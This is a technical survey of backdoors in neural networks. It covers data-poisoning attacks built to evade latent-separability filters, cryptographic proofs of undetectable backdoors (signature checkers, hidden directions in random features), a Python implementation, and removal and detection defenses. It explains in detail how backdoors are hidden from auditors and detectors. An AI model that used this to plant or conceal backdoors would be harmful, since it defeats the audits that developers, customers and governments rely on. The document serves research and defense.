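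Doan and colleagues tested their backdoor against Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs an abnormally small patch. This requires only the model and some clean images, so an auditor of a released model could run it. Neural Cleanse raised no alarm on their backdoor or on WaNet, an older attack that warps the image slightly and that, according to Doan and colleagues, activation clustering detects. Evading Neural Cleanse therefore seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on hiding in the latent representations, since no small patch can imitate faint noise or a warp.

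These two attacks fit a suspect developer much better than the hidden trigger does. Both still install the backdoor through poisoned examples, and the extra work is modest. Tan and Shokri defeated the filters with 30 additional passes through the data, though the VGG network needed 1,000 to withstand pruning.

These attacks, however, hide the trace only in one particular set of weights. The poisoned images are as conspicuous as before. When Tan and Shokri trained ordinary networks on the same poisoned data, the filters found nearly all of it. A defender who has the data can ignore the attacker's network and train a new one. An auditor who has only the weights, and perhaps a few triggered inputs recovered after an incident, can't do that, and those inputs would look normal in the layer that people usually check.

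Doan and colleagues matched the distributions only in the last hidden layer, so the distributions in other layers may differ. Their network labels the same picture differently when the noise is added, so the two versions must produce different activations somewhere in the network, and an auditor who had both could look for that difference.

### Removing the separation with data alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker could also avoid latent separability without interfering with the training. In their setting, the attacker controls only a small part of the data, and the victim trains a network from scratch in the ordinary way.

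They started from the two usual explanations for the traces, that the network learns an overwhelming signal for the trigger and that it learns the trigger separately from the main task. Their attack counters both by keeping the correct labels on some of the triggered images. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify those images, so training limits the trigger's signal and makes the network combine it with the rest of the picture.

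On its own, this would also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues made the triggers in the training data fainter or less complete than the one the attacker uses later. The full trigger is strong enough to activate the backdoor despite the resistance the model learned in training. The training triggers also vary from image to image, so that the poisoned images scatter instead of forming one cluster.

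Tang and colleagues' cover images also contain a trigger and keep their correct labels, but they come from chosen classes, so the network can learn a simple rule about which classes the trigger affects. Qi and colleagues drew their cover images at random from all classes, so no such rule fits.

They built two versions. Adap-Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. For CIFAR-10, each version used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. Adap-Blend also used 150 correctly labelled images containing the trigger, and Adap-Patch used 300. For comparison, they ran six earlier attacks with 150 mislabelled or otherwise poisoned images each. All figures below are percentages averaged over three runs, and the four columns on the right show the share of the poison each filter removed.

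| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend (faint picture) | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA (invisible, differs by image) | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic (depends on the input) | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| CL (correct labels) | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
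| TaCT (Tang and colleagues' attack) | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison from every earlier attack but almost none from the two new ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. After the defender deleted what SPECTRE flagged and retrained the model, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. When the defender used the spectral filter instead, they succeeded 62.0% and 93.1% of the time.

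The zeros for activation clustering are weaker evidence of stealth, because it also removed nothing from two of the earlier attacks. The 150 poisoned images make up about 3% of the target class, a far smaller share than in the original clustering experiments. The spectral filter did slightly better than chance, deleting about 4.5% of the clean images and 10% to 13% of the poisoned ones.

Qi and colleagues found that the small number of poisoned images doesn't explain the result, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from the plain Blend attack when they cut it to 50 images. The varied patches don't explain it either. When they used the same patches as in Adap-Patch but left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. Adap-Blend needs both the correctly labelled images and the weaker, varied triggers. Leaving out those images raised the removal rate from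 6.9% to 67.3%, while leaving out only the weaker, varied triggers raised it to 28.0% and cut the attack's success rate to 52.1%.

The results were more mixed in other settings. With VGG-16 in place of the smaller ResNet-20 network, the spectral filter removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poison and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's, though SPECTRE still found none. On German traffic signs, the spectral filter removed 74.4% of Adap-Patch's poison, but also a quarter of the clean images. SPECTRE removed nothing from either adaptive attack on that dataset, but it also removed nothing from three of the four earlier attacks, so its failure there is not evidence that the adaptive attacks are stealthier. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the poison from both ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones, as sharp a contrast as on CIFAR-10.

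### The price of hiding

Every correctly labelled triggered image teaches the network to ignore the trigger a little. Qi and colleagues held the number of mislabelled images in Adap-Blend at 150 and varied the others:

| Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
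| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% |

Evading SPECTRE completely lowered the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points, and poisoning more than 200 images gave the attacker no further benefit. A backdoor that works three times in four is good enough for an attacker who can try again, but unreliable if there is only one chance.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can't simply add more poison to make the attack reliable, as one who doesn't care about hiding can. Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 mislabelled images and 58.2% with 100. But as the number approached 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger was by then so common in the data that the network learned a strong signal for it despite the restraint.

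*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested both attacks alongside eight others and found that the two gave inconsistent results. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on each of three other datasets. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 lowered its success rate to 30.1%. Adap-Blend was more consistent, succeeding 54% to 88% of the time with 0.3% poisoned. Qi and colleagues had needed stronger triggers and more poison to make Adap-Patch work on Imagenette, so some of these failures probably come from settings that did not suit the dataset. A developer could tune the settings against its own training run.

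Tajalli and colleagues also warn that a small trace is not evidence of stealth if the attack failed to install the backdoor, since triggered images then look clean only because the network treats them as clean.

Even where the attacks worked, the latent representations of poisoned and clean images still differed. Qi and colleagues showed this by telling an algorithm which images were poisoned and having it look for the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. The groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, and the filters missed the remaining difference because they had to find it without labels. Qi and colleagues say that attackers who control the training have already made the two groups fully indistinguishable in the latent representations, but they leave open whether attackers can do so by poisoning the data alone.

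The remaining difference may also be larger for the trigger that the attacker uses at test time. Tajalli and colleagues applied two measures to their CIFAR-10 networks with 0.3% poison. The silhouette score, computed on the poisoned training images, was 0.149 for Adap-Blend and 0.276 for plain Blend, so the new attack's images stood out less. But Doan and colleagues' version of the Wasserstein distance, computed on test images with the full trigger, showed no improvement, at 2.10 for Adap-Blend and 2.08 for plain Blend. This is probably because the faint training triggers are well hidden and the full one is not. If so, an auditor who obtained a few real triggered inputs might be able to detect them, at least when the developer has relied on the data and left the training objective alone.

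### Other tests on the same backdoors

The attacks defeat all four filters in the CIFAR-10 table, but those filters work on the training set, so an auditor who has only the model's weights could not have used them. Methods that examine the trained model matter more to such an auditor, and several have had some success against these attacks.

Qi and colleagues tested a few defenses themselves. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a suspicious patch and then tries to repair the model, cut Adap-Patch's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2%. It left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%, presumably because no small patch can have the same effect as a picture spread over the whole image. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy. It reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to 9.5% and Adap-Patch's to 19.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by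 about ten points, and users never learn whether the model had a backdoor.

STRIP checks each input as it arrives by overlaying other images on it and testing whether the predicted label stays suspiciously constant. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered images but only 7.4% of Adap-Blend's, which is below the false-alarm rate. The attacker can respond by using a weaker trigger. One weaker trigger lowered STRIP's detection rate to 35%, but the attack then worked only 59.7% of the time.

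Later detectors have had mixed results too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that its detector, MMBD-CSO, performs well against Adap-Blend and stays accurate against a variant whose trigger increasingly overlaps with the normal features of the target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a test on 88 clean models and 88 backdoored ones, the latter split between Adap-Patch and another evasive attack, LOTUS. The detector DQ identified the Adap-Patch models accurately but missed the LOTUS ones, while the detector MM-BD failed on both. The two studies tested different versions of Qi and colleagues' attack, so they don't show whether MMBD-CSO or DQ is better.

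The weights may also carry traces of a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues computed an upper bound on how strongly any single channel of a network can amplify its input. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 6.09 for a clean network, 7.99 for one with a BadNets backdoor and 9.91 for one with Adap-Patch, with both attacks at 0.3% poison. By this measure Adap-Patch, which SPECTRE missed entirely, looked more abnormal than BadNets, which every filter caught. But each figure comes from a single network, and one with Adap-Blend at 5% poison scored 5.60, lower than the clean network. An auditor would need to know how much the bound varies among clean models before drawing any conclusion from it.

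Adap-Patch escaped SPECTRE completely but failed against Neural Cleanse, a method published two years before SPECTRE. The attack's success against four filters is good evidence that those filters are unsafe to rely on, because they share an assumption that an attacker can break with a few hundred images, but it isn't evidence about tests that rest on other assumptions. Only a proof could cover those tests too, and the first such proofs concern backdoors that a developer plants by means other than poisoned data.

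## The 2022 proof that a backdoor can be undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on its own records and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank cannot detect that the key exists with any efficient test.

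### Undetectability as a game

The definition involves three algorithms. Train, the honest one, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The attacker has the other two. Backdoor takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The altered input x′ is the trigger, and the flipped answer is the payload.

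Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting model to a distinguisher, which must guess which algorithm produced it. If the distinguisher answers "backdoored" with probability p for backdoored models and q for honest ones, it guesses correctly with probability ½ + (p − q)/2. Computational undetectability means that no efficient distinguisher does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, whatever the data. The distinguisher has either black-box or white-box access to the model, and in the strongest results it is given both the weights and the training data.

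The definition implies that the backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise the distinguisher could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. It also implies that a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest training algorithm. The bank can specify that algorithm in its contract, but an auditor of a model released by a foreign developer may not know what the honest algorithm would have been.

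The definition allows Backdoor to poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably fail the test of undetectability, because the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues catches it. That reason is weak now that Qi and colleagues have built poison that evades the filter, but Kaneko has since offered a different reason.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns whether watching the backdoor in use helps someone produce new triggers. One observer has the model and can ask the attacker to activate as many inputs as she has time for. She then tries to produce a new trigger, meaning an input the attacker did not give her that is close to another input but gets a different answer. A second observer tries to do the same with only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first observer has at most a negligibly better chance of success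 than the second. The definition has to compare the two because honestly trained classifiers often have adversarial examples, inputs on which a tiny change alters the answer, and both observers might find some.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a simple backdoor from a checksum. The attacker splits the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each. The bit determines whether the group needs an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates to pass. When all n groups pass, the network outputs the sign of one chosen coordinate instead of its ordinary answer. An ordinary input passes all n checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group, plus one more to choose the answer. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggering inputs can find the secret bits.

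A digital signature removes this weakness. In a signature scheme, the owner has a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Even after seeing valid signatures on many messages they chose, an efficient forger with the public key has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature.

The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a block σ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model is

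h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get the answer it wants, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits for an n-bit signature. In the loan example, these could be in the least significant digits of the numbers on the form.

The backdoored and honest models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A distinguisher that found such an input by querying the model would have forged a signature, so every answer it gets matches the honest model's, except with negligible probability. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), which is about as weak an assumption as cryptography has. Non-replicability follows similarly, because every trigger an observer sees is a signed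 message, and producing a new one would mean forging a signature.

Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger either, since the model contains only the public key. Trigger inversion of the kind Neural Cleanse performs would therefore fail, however much the search was improved.

But the weights do show that something is wrong, because they contain a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and a switch that chooses between their outputs. Honest training would not produce either part. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone inspecting the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. They also describe a checker, built from a lattice-based signature scheme, that fits into a four-layer network of threshold and sine units. This checker would add little to a large model and might look more natural, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed.

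In most natural designs, further training on ordinary data doesn't erase the checker. The checker always rejects such data, and small changes to its weights don't change its output, so the gradients for those weights are zero. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a whole network by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then can't alter the output, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent has no effect. This is of doubtful use to an attacker, because a customer whose fine-tuning changed nothing would surely investigate.

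### A hidden direction in random weights

To survive the white-box game, the attacker must leave no extra part to find. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the method draws a vector gᵢ from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction) and a random offset bᵢ between 0 and 1, and computes the feature

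φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training never changes these numbers. It only fits the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier answers with the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

The attacker first draws a secret vector k, the key, with only a few non-zero coordinates. It then draws each gᵢ from a doctored distribution in which gᵢ · k always lies very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −7.5. To activate the backdoor it adds the key to the input. Writing gᵢ · k as N + ½ for some whole number N, we get

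cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + 2πN + π) = −φᵢ(x).

Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer whatever output weights it has learned. Since the products are only close to half-integers, the flip can fail when the original sum was near zero. The proof that the backdoor works therefore assumes that every input is at least some minimum distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

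The company planting the backdoor trains on the customer's own data and follows the agreed learning algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random draw that supplies the first layer. If the customer demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, the company could truthfully provide one.

### Why the hidden direction is hard to find

The doctored vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They follow an ordinary bell curve in every direction at right angles to the key. If the key has 10 non-zero coordinates, its length is 2√10, or about 6.3, and the layers are about 0.16 standard deviations apart. With layers this close together, the variance along the key is almost exactly what it would be for honest vectors. Spectral methods detect directions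 with unusual variance, so they don't reveal the key's direction.

An auditor with unlimited time could test one direction after another until the layers appeared. The backdoor is thus only computationally undetectable, and the proof has to show that no efficient method does much better than such a search. It relies on continuous learning with errors, a problem that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang posed in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a standard Gaussian vector. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

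z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ a scale factor and e a little noise. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which case it is in. Keeping only the vectors y whose z lies near ½ gives the pancakes.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think this problem is hard even for quantum computers and have based much of the next generation of encryption on that assumption.

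Suppose an efficient auditor could recognise the backdoored networks. Someone who didn't know whether a set of vectors came from a Gaussian or from the pancake distribution could install them as a first layer, train the output weights honestly and give the auditor the resulting network. The auditor's verdict would settle which distribution the vectors came from, which would solve the lattice problem. So no such auditor can exist if the lattice problem has no efficient solution.

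Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for random ReLU networks, whose features are max(0, gᵢ · x). The classifier outputs yes if the average feature exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the gᵢ with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values gᵢ · x, and because max(0, ·) discards the negative ones, the average rises above the threshold. The backdoor can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse. The extra variance is small enough to get lost among the chance variations of a finite sample. Finding the direction is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, that is, if no efficient algorithm can spot a modest group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network.

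| Backdoor | Hidden from | What the attacker changes | Hardness assumption | Can an observer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Queries only | Adds a component | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | Queries and weights | Random draw of the first layer | Lattice problems | Yes |
| Random ReLU features | Queries and weights | Random draw of the first layer | Planted clique | Yes |

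The white-box guarantee comes with the weakness shown in the last column. Anyone who sees one input both before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to get the key, and use it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### What the white-box proofs assume

Both white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. Training adjusts every layer in nearly all modern models, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training.

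The proofs also require a known distribution of honest weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives this as a main limitation of the 2022 framework, since no one can write down a formula for the weights of a pretrained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise expects that a proof for trained networks would require a mathematical description of their weights, and calls finding one an open problem. Both papers try to extend the idea to deeper networks. The lack of a formula also helps the attacker, because an auditor who can't say what honest weights look like will struggle to show that a given set of weights contains a backdoor.

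Finally, the attacker must control the random draw. A customer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself, or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly, and then requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works only where the company provides just computing power, not where the customer also relies on its expertise. A state-directed developer that releases its own model is even further from the case where this defence works. The developer has already chosen the architecture, the data and the random seed before the auditor becomes involved.

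### The backdoor in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper contains algorithms and proofs but no working program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, wrote one with two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy. The team, from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, wanted to know whether the attack requires special cryptographic tools and found that it doesn't.

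Their main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, 1,200 random features, a key with 10 non-zero coordinates and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one trained without a backdoor. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers. In theory, it should have flipped nearly 100%, and Collins and colleagues traced the gap to a setting that let the products gᵢ · k differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. When they reduced this limit to 0.001, the real key flipped at least 99.8% of answers.

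They then compared backdoored and honest models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pancakes are designed to pass tests like the ones on the weights, which check whether individual weights follow a bell curve and whether any direction has too much variance. Nobody searched for the layers themselves. The team also ran the tests on pairs of honest models to rule out that the tests were too weak to detect a difference. Those pairs passed too, but they would also have passed if the tests were too weak.

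The sizes were also small, with at most 128 coordinates in the inputs and at most 40 non-zero coordinates in the keys. Collins and colleagues warn that these values may have no cryptographic meaning. Hardness results of this kind describe what happens as the numbers grow, so small cases can still be easy, as factoring 15 is. The program shows that the backdoor works and is easy to build, but the claim that nobody can detect it still rests on the proof.

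Collins and colleagues also point out a risk that the proof doesn't cover. The attacker adds the same key every time, so someone who logs inputs might notice the same shift in otherwise unrelated ones.

### An outsider can do better without the key

The 2022 proofs show that the white-box backdoors are hidden, but not that the key gives its owner much advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed what an attacker without the key could do. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing its owner with the best efficient outsider, and a value above 1 means the owner can do something that no such outsider can. For the random Fourier features backdoor the value is below 1, because an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the owner can. Bogdanov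 and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

The Python experiment gives some evidence of the same thing. As a control, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key to the inputs, and it flipped 48.9% of the answers. They correctly read this as chance level, but it also means that a random shift changes the answer about half the time. If different shifts succeed more or less independently, an outsider would need about two attempts to flip a particular answer.

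This doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it does mean the backdoor should worry the bank less, because any competent stranger could already manipulate its classifier. Only someone with the private key can use the signature backdoor, but an inspector may well see it. Neither of the 2022 designs therefore gives a developer control over a model that is both secret and exclusive.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

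Even if a user can't detect a backdoor, they may be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on many copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers, so that small changes to the input have little effect. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

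Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that averaging nearby answers is the wrong approach against a malicious developer, who can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input with little loss of average accuracy. Their method avoids that neighbourhood. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

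The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls involves random numbers and fails at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

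Suppose a model predicts a number, and the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender wants a safe prediction at a point x*, which the attacker may have chosen. The defender picks two random points on a line with x*, so that each taken alone is a typical input. The suspect model passed its accuracy test, so it must be right about most typical inputs. The defender fits a line to the model's answers at the two points and extends it to x* to get a prediction there, then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the predictions. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables.

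The method magnifies small errors, because the random points tend to lie far from x*. With n input variables, the basic guarantee is that the prediction will be within δ of the ideal one if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a function of 100 variables, guaranteeing a prediction within $1,000 requires a suspect model that is usually within 50 cents. If the truth is a polynomial of degree d, the magnification is roughly (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. For 100 variables and degree 2, that is 160,000.

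Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also clean whole models when the inputs are strings of bits and the true function is close to a combination of parity functions with large coefficients, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their coefficients from trusted data, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

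All these guarantees depend on two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The true answers must also have the simple form that the method requires, on inputs drawn uniformly from a known range. The defender generally has to assume this second condition holds, and the paper shows that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the distribution. The conditions might hold for a simple scoring formula, but not for a model that writes text or code, because that task is far from a low-degree polynomial and nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that users will send.

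Removal also meets a different need from an audit. It guarantees that the cleaned predictions are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. That is enough for a bank that only cares about sound loan decisions, but a government deciding whether to trust a developer would still not know whether the developer's model had a backdoor.

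## Undetectable backdoors written into the weights of practical networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights, which are far from anything a government would want to audit. Three papers from 2026 try to extend the guarantee to deeper networks. In two, the attacker edits the weights of an image classifier after training, and in the third, the attacker tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. None uses poisoned data. Each paper has to define what an honest model would look like, and much of the doubt about their guarantees comes from that definition.

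### A signal in the last layers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton, describes an attack named Sparse Backdoor. The attack starts from an honestly trained image classifier. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. In the team's ResNet-18 network, the encoder produces 512 features. With ten classes, the last layer has ten columns of 512 weights. To score a class, the layer multiplies each feature by the matching weight in that class's column and adds the results.

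The attack leaves the encoder alone and changes the columns:

1. Choose a small random set of k features (22 of the 512 in ResNet-18).
2. Search for a faint pattern, changing no pixel by more than 24 levels out of 255, that moves the encoder's output along those k features when added to an image. The pattern is the trigger. The average movement along those features, scaled to length 1, is the secret direction s.
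3. Replace each column w with w + η + ξs, where η is Gaussian noise spread over all 512 weights and ξ is a random number drawn separately for each column.
4. Give the largest ξ to the column of the class that the attacker wants.

A triggered image has a large component along s, which raises the score of the attacker's class more than the others. An ordinary image should have very little component along s, so its scores should hardly change. In a network with several fully connected layers, each layer passes the signal to a new secret direction in the next.

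The noise η contributes nothing to the backdoor. The team added it because the proof needs it.

### The sparse PCA problem

The proof relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem behind the ReLU backdoor of 2022. The solver receives t vectors with d coordinates each and must decide whether they all come from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), or all come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown unit vector with only k non-zero coordinates. In the second case, the variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. Under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the two cases when k is at most about √d and θ is far below k√(log d / t).

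Ordinary spectral analysis looks for the direction in which the vectors vary most. With few vectors in many dimensions, it will find a striking direction even if nobody planted one. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, the greatest variance that chance alone produces is about (1 + √(d/t))². For ten columns of 512 weights (t = 10, d = 512), that is 66, although the true variance in every direction is 1. A secret direction with θ = 5 has a variance of only 6, so it doesn't stand out from the directions that vary by chance. Because the secret direction is sparse, an auditor with unlimited time could find it by examining every possible set of 22 coordinates separately, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ such sets.

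Poisoning in a training set is much easier to detect with the same kind of analysis. The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues had thousands of examples per class, which reduces the effect of chance, and the poison shifted a whole group of examples away from the class average. In the bird class, it raised the top singular value by about a third. Training determines the size of that shift, so an attacker who only supplies data can't set it directly, while one who writes the weights can choose θ.

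The proof is similar to the one for random Fourier features. Someone trying to solve a sparse PCA problem could scale its vectors to the size of the noise and add them to the columns of a clean model. The result would be the clean model plus noise if the vectors were purely Gaussian, and exactly a backdoored model if they had extra variance along a secret direction. An auditor who could tell these two models apart could therefore solve the sparse PCA problem.

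The guarantee is weaker than the one for the 2022 signature checker. The auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but it is not guaranteed to become negligible in the cryptographic sense. The team explains that it cannot obtain a negligible bound because known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search.

### Attack success and the detectors

The team tested three kinds of network on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each row gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

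| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
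| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the averages in the table range from 0.2 to 9.1. The vision transformer lost very little accuracy. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, though an attacker could discard the poor runs before publishing.

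To measure stealth, the team ran three detectors on 90 backdoored models and on 90 clean models with only the noise added. All three use trigger inversion, searching for a trigger among changes to the image (Neural Cleanse), to the features (FeatureRE) or to both (UNICORN). The distinguishing advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models a detector flags and the share of clean models it flags, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The advantage averaged 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an overall average of 0.12.

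In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the backdoored models and 31 of the clean ones. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean models, mostly because it flagged every model of one type and none of another. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored and 15 clean models, so it may have detected a real difference, but far too weakly to rely on. None of the three searches the weights for a sparse direction, which is the kind of search the proof is meant to rule out.

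Retraining the last layers on a few hundred clean images removed the backdoor in some cases and left it intact in others. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on the small network and the vision transformer after 20 passes through the data. On house numbers, its success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. Accuracy recovered almost at once, which could persuade a user that the model was safe. A user could also take the recovery as a warning, because the small network gained five points on CIFAR-10 from one pass over about 500 images, and an honestly trained network probably would not improve that much.

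### What the proof counts as clean

The team's proof compares w + η + ξs with w + η, the original model with noise in the same columns, because there is no formula for honestly trained weights. The team justifies this choice by how the noisy copy behaves. It gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, its accuracy was within 0.24 points of the original's, and it has no backdoor. They argue that any sound detector must therefore pass the noisy copy, and a detector that passes it must also pass the backdoored model.

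The argument works for detectors that judge a model only by its behaviour. But an auditor with the weights may also ask how they were produced. Honest developers have no reason to add Gaussian noise to a few columns and publish the result. A test that flagged every model with such noise would be useless in the team's game, because it would flag all the clean copies too, but it might work very well in practice, because nobody releases those copies. The proof doesn't show that noisy columns are hard to recognise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* similarly objects that the comparison model no longer comes from any natural distribution of weights.

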